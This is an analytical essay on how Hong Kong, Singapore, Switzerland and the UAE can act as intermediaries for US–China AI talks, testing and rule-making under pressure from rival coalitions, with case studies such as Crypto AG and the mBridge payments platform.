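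The oldest method is to restrict market access by raising tariffs or refusing a country's product certificates. Withholding technology can work faster. Chip licences are the familiar example, and access to AI models is becoming another. In June 2026 the US abruptly restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*. A country that relies on American forces for its defence also has a reason not to annoy the US, even without a threat. Powers can use law too. The US blacklists foreign companies, and China wrote a new security law for Hong Kong.

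In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of a declaration on AI policy. American officials planned to warn them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain coalition, and a body with conflicting expectations. The draft did not name WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". Reuters did not know when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first (Jerusalem Post, 2026).

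American officials may not need to send a threat of expulsion from Pax Silica to keep a government out of WAICO. Suppose the government values membership of Pax Silica at 10 and membership of WAICO at 1. Joining WAICO is not worth the risk if the chance of expulsion from Pax Silica is above one in ten, so even a threat that is probably empty can deter the government from joining.

The calculation changes if American promises look unreliable. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer doubted that countries would want to bet on Trump's policies when they might not last. A government that halves its valuation of Pax Silica for this reason can accept a one-in-five chance of expulsion. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models gave governments some grounds for lowering their valuations.

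China can also apply pressure. It has used its hold on critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs, and Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models.

### Hong Kong as a gateway

Until 2020, American trade law treated Hong Kong separately from the rest of China, so a company there could import some technology that a company in Shenzhen could not. On 30 June that year, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without going through the city's legislature. Two weeks later President Trump ordered an end to the separate treatment, and in December the Commerce Department stopped listing Hong Kong as a separate export destination.

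Under Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, courts can imprison people for life for secession, subversion, terrorism or collusion with foreign forces. In March 2024 the city's own legislature added offences such as espionage and external interference. The 2024 law's definition of state secrets can cover scientific and technological information if disclosing it would probably endanger national security.

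These laws could deter researchers from reporting safety problems. If a researcher in Singapore found that a widely used mainland Chinese model gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent, telling the American safety institute would be routine. A researcher at a Hong Kong university would want legal advice first, and might decide to say nothing. No prosecution of this kind is publicly known, but the definition is broad enough to worry a careful researcher.

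Track 2 talks face a similar problem, because the crime of collusion includes asking a foreign government for sanctions. In December 2025 judges convicted the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai, partly on that ground, and two months later sentenced him to 20 years. A Hong Kong scholar would be taking a risk by telling visiting Americans that their chip controls were working and should stay.

Beijing nevertheless wants Hong Kong to be a gateway. At a conference there in April 2026, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator, praised the city's position connecting China with the world, according to *HK well-placed to boost AI cooperation* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily. John Lee, the city's leader, said that the Hong Kong side of a new technology zone on the border with Shenzhen had attracted more than 70 tenants. The two sides are working out how to move research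 materials across the boundary. Li quotes a Slovak minister and the head of a telecoms industry group, but no American official.

*Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement* (Wong, 2024) makes the fullest argument for the city as a venue for Americans and Chinese. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, proposed that American AI companies open research offices in the city in return for access to the neighbouring Guangdong market. They could then compare safety practices with mainland firms. Wong conceded that chips, military strategy and intelligence would be off limits, and that OpenAI did not let people in Hong Kong use ChatGPT.

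That July OpenAI went further and blocked developers in the city. Lawrence Cheung, the chief technology officer of a government-backed industry body, said his staff often didn't know whether to approach Western counterparts, who might not have "the freedom" to work with them (The Star's *Hong Kong’s AI efforts connect China and rest of the world*). No leading American developer seems to have taken up anything like Wong's bargain, which would require Beijing to open part of its market and Washington to tolerate the result. Hong Kong controls neither decision.

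Hong Kong is therefore a Chinese venue, though an unusually convenient one. Americans can enter without a visa, use an uncensored internet and find lawyers who know both systems. The city is most useful when Beijing wants to let foreigners examine something on Chinese soil under procedures they recognise, as it did with the audit files in 2022. It is less useful for ordinary talks, which can be held on the mainland, as when Trump and Xi met just over the border in Shenzhen in November 2026.

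### Singapore and the WAICO invitation

Singapore officially said it would consider the WAICO invitation. MDDI also told parliament that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no position on either WAICO or Pax Silica. The minister, Josephine Teo, called one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives "less meaningful" than Singapore's overall relationship with each partner. She cited other groups Singapore belongs to, including a UN-linked commission on AI with American and Chinese members and a grouping of 108 small states.

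This answer treats each membership as a separate arrangement with its own purpose. The draft American letter rests on the opposite view, that joining Pax Silica is a commitment to one side. In January 2026, MDDI (2026) presented Pax Silica as a non-binding statement that would bring business to Singapore's factories and data centres. The San Francisco Declaration is harder to describe that way. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the signatories, including Singapore and the UAE, calling themselves "aligned partners". They also promise to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology more strongly.

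Singapore still faced American pressure after signing. The next day, the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring a licence for most advanced chips sent there.

Singapore has good reasons to accept China's invitation to join WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks membership would give the country more say over AI standards if WAICO proves substantive and independent, according to SUN MEDIA's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026). Miguel Alberto Gomez, of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, thinks joining could help Singapore obtain technology it cannot develop itself and depend less on the US. As a member of both WAICO and Pax Silica, Singapore could also link its neighbours, since it and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members of Pax Silica, while Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed up to WAICO.

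The main argument against Singapore joining WAICO is that Washington might retaliate by restricting its access to technology. WAICO's founding signatories include Russia and Cuba, both under American sanctions (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)), and their presence would make membership harder to defend in Washington. WAICO's rules also allow observers, and an observer's seat would give Singapore much of the information at less risk. Singapore does not seem to have announced a decision by early December.

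Singaporean diplomats often say that they choose principles, not sides. Tommy Koh, who retired in 2026 after 55 years in the foreign ministry, argued that autonomy lets the country uphold its principles and act in its own interests (Tham (2026), *Singapore’s foreign policy based on realism*). Singapore has sometimes upheld its principles to its own disadvantage. In 1983, when Koh was its ambassador to the UN, it voted to deplore the American invasion of Grenada. In 2022 it imposed its own sanctions on Russia without waiting for the Security Council.

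China has also tested this policy. In 2016 Singapore annoyed China by calling for respect for the international ruling on the South China Sea. That November, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan and kept them for two months. The officers cited a missing permit, but China's foreign ministry used the seizure to protest against Singapore's military ties with Taiwan.

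Rival powers can find a government that sometimes votes against its friends more useful than one that never takes a position, because they know in advance what it will object to. The US and China both still deal with Singapore. It has held joint military exercises with the US since 1981 and lets American forces use its air and naval bases. In May 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, held talks in Beijing and travelled straight on to North Korea (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Visit of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan to Beijing*, 2026), a trip that few members of an American-led coalition could have made.

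### Swiss neutrality since 2022

The law of neutrality, which dates mainly from the Hague Conventions of 1907, forbids neutral states to give military help to either side in a war. It does not forbid economic sanctions, so the Swiss government considered Switzerland still neutral when it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia on 28 February 2022. Russia disagreed and so refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine in Moscow. European governments, by contrast, complained that Switzerland did too little for Ukraine, because it refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition.

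Beijing's conduct since then suggests that the sanctions did little damage to Switzerland's standing in China. In May 2024 Chinese officials went to Geneva for the AI talks with the US. A month later China stayed away from a Swiss peace conference on Ukraine, objecting that Russia had not been invited. It returned to Geneva for the tariff talks in May 2025. Beijing seems to judge each meeting by the guest list and the agenda more than by Swiss policy on Russia.

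Switzerland has also been careful with China. In 2022 it decided not to adopt the EU's sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of the Uyghurs, and in 2024 it began talks with Beijing on updating their free trade agreement. Critics can fairly call this selective, since Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia, but it probably makes Geneva more acceptable to Chinese diplomats. Russia has softened towards Switzerland in practice, and in February 2026 it sent negotiators to Geneva for American-led talks with Ukraine.

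The Crypto AG affair raises a harder problem for testing in Switzerland than for talks there. Crypto AG, based in Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because it was Swiss. In February 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened its machines so they could read customers' messages. That November, Swiss parliamentarians concluded that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993.

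A sealed computer for testing rival countries' models would depend on the same kind of trust. A Chinese laboratory asked to load its model's weights into a machine in a Swiss government building would have good reason to fear a repeat of Crypto AG. The Swiss could let engineers from both sides choose the machine's parts, inspect it and take it apart afterwards. That would cost more than relying on a reputation for discretion, but it would work better.

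The American tariffs of 2025 showed that hosting talks earns a country little goodwill. In August, three months after the US–China tariff talks in Geneva, Trump imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods. Washington lowered the rate to 15 per cent in November, after Swiss companies had promised to invest US$200 billion in the US.

A government in that position may hesitate to use the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to promote binding rules that the White House dislikes. Switzerland's refusal to join either coalition may also become harder to sustain in Europe. In late June 2026 the EU and several European governments signed up to Pax Silica, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). They kept the EU's AI rules when they joined, and a European official told Axios that this legislation was "not up for negotiation".

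### The UAE and the cost of American favour

Washington has mostly used rewards to press the UAE. On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the country into an export control group for close allies and lifted restrictions on exporting advanced chips to it, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The licence requirement that the department restored in November applies to a group the UAE left in July, so it should not affect Emirati buyers unless officials have since moved the country back.

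The July change also removed the licence conditions that had limited Chinese use of Emirati data centres. The November rule on remote access restores part of that limit because it applies in every country.

Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42, the state-linked AI company, would become mostly American-owned. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, still describes the national goal as "strategic autonomy", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Sharaf wants trusted partners to help set technology controls rather than have those controls imposed on them.

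It is unclear how far the UAE has distanced itself from China. According to CSIS, G42's stakes in Chinese companies reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by the same national security adviser who chairs G42. Beijing did not publicly protest when G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and CSIS asked whether the two governments had a quiet understanding. If so, the UAE may still be able to speak frankly to Beijing, but that understanding would also make American officials trust it less.

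The war that the US and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has made the UAE less useful as neutral ground. Iran attacked Gulf states in return, and data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among the first targets. When Just Security published an analysis in July, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the campus that G42 is building for OpenAI.

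Just Security estimated how the war affects the economics of data centres in the UAE. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the US. The estimate assumed a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the investment. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE earns less than one in the US. The war also leaves the UAE more dependent on American protection, and Just Security describes the country as a vocal supporter of the American side.

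The UAE has been a very effective go-between for Russia and Ukraine. In January 2024 it helped arrange a prisoner exchange that returned 230 Ukrainians and 248 Russians, the first exchange in almost five months. By August 2025 it had, by its own count, completed 17 such mediations covering more than 4,600 prisoners. It never joined the Western sanctions on Russia, and it stayed on good terms with Ukraine.

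Prisoner exchanges suit a go-between whose word one side may doubt. Each government can count the prisoners it receives, so neither has to believe what the UAE tells it about the other. Some AI tasks are similar. If the United States and China agreed to exchange test results, each might fear handing over its own and receiving nothing. A third country could hold both sealed files and release them at the same moment, though it could not tell them whether either side had reported its results honestly.

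### What happened to mBridge

Central banks have already built shared technology across the divide between China and other countries. In 2021 the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the UAE began developing mBridge, a platform for international payments, with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS is based in Basel, Switzerland, and serves central banks, including those of the US and China.

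Normally, when a Thai importer pays an Emirati supplier, the money passes through a chain of banks, often in dollars and via New York. On mBridge, the central banks issue digital versions of their currencies on a shared ledger. The importer's bank swaps digital baht for digital dirhams and sends them straight to the supplier's bank. Both halves of the swap happen together within seconds, so neither bank can pay and get nothing back. Twenty commercial banks made more than 160 payments and currency trades, worth about US$22 million, in a six-week trial in 2022.

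The mBridge platform was ready for early commercial use by June 2024, when Saudi Arabia's central bank joined. That October, at a summit in Kazan, Russian President Vladimir Putin promoted new payment systems independent of the dollar for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A week later, the head of the BIS, Agustín Carstens, announced that the BIS was leaving mBridge.

Carstens said that the project had matured enough for its partners to run it, and that politics had nothing to do with the decision. This is plausible, since the BIS develops prototypes and doesn't operate payment systems. But he also stressed that the BIS could not let countries under sanctions use its products, and the timing made many observers doubt the official explanation. The project's maturity and political concerns may both have played a part.

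The remaining partners kept mBridge going. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, estimated that mBridge had handled about US$55 billion in payments by late 2025, roughly 95 per cent of it in digital yuan. Meanwhile, the BIS was working on another payments project, Agorá, with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and six other central banks, including Switzerland's. Hong Kong and the UAE were now part of a mainly Chinese system, while Switzerland had joined a Western one.

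mBridge became a political problem as soon as it worked, because avoiding dollars weakens American sanctions. An AI project could become one too if it helped one side escape the other's controls. A shared test for data leaks would carry little of this risk, while a common standard for data centres that run Chinese chips would carry more because it might help Huawei's customers abroad. Partners in a joint project should agree at the start on who takes over if the neutral sponsor leaves, and each should keep its own copy of the software and records.

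### Functions that survive the pressure

The table shows which services each place could still offer, and to whom, in December 2026.

| Function | Hong Kong | Singapore | Switzerland | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting officials | China and its visitors | US, China and EU | US, China and EU | US, Russia and Ukraine; the Iran war makes visits riskier |
| Carrying messages | To Beijing | To Washington or Beijing, on facts it has checked | Between any two that give it a mandate | To Washington; sealed exchanges |
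| Drafting and matching rules | Chinese and English versions for anyone | US, China and EU, if voluntary | US, China and EU; existing legal duties | Little so far |
| Testing models | Chinese companies' records, for foreign inspectors | US and EU; Chinese testers on public models | All three in principle, once it hires testers | American models |
| Renting out computing power | Chinese customers | US and EU; small amounts for China | Small amounts for all three | Mainly US |

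China is the hardest of the three to serve. Only Singapore and Switzerland can offer Beijing a place that is neither Chinese nor openly aligned with Washington, and Singapore's claim to neutrality has weakened since it signed the San Francisco Declaration. Singapore could partly restore that claim by starting a joint test with a Chinese laboratory, which would damage its relations with Washington less than joining WAICO would.

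A crisis over Taiwan would put Switzerland and Singapore under much greater strain. If the EU imposed sanctions on China, Switzerland would have to decide whether to follow, as it did over Russia. American commanders might ask to use Singapore's bases. Beijing could then reject either country as an intermediary just when a warning about a dangerous AI incident was most likely to fail to get through.

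Switzerland's experience with Iran gives some reason to hope that a jurisdiction can adopt sanctions and remain an intermediary. Switzerland adopted many of the EU's sanctions on Iran in 2011 and still carried messages between Washington and Tehran in 2020, because both governments wanted to keep communicating.
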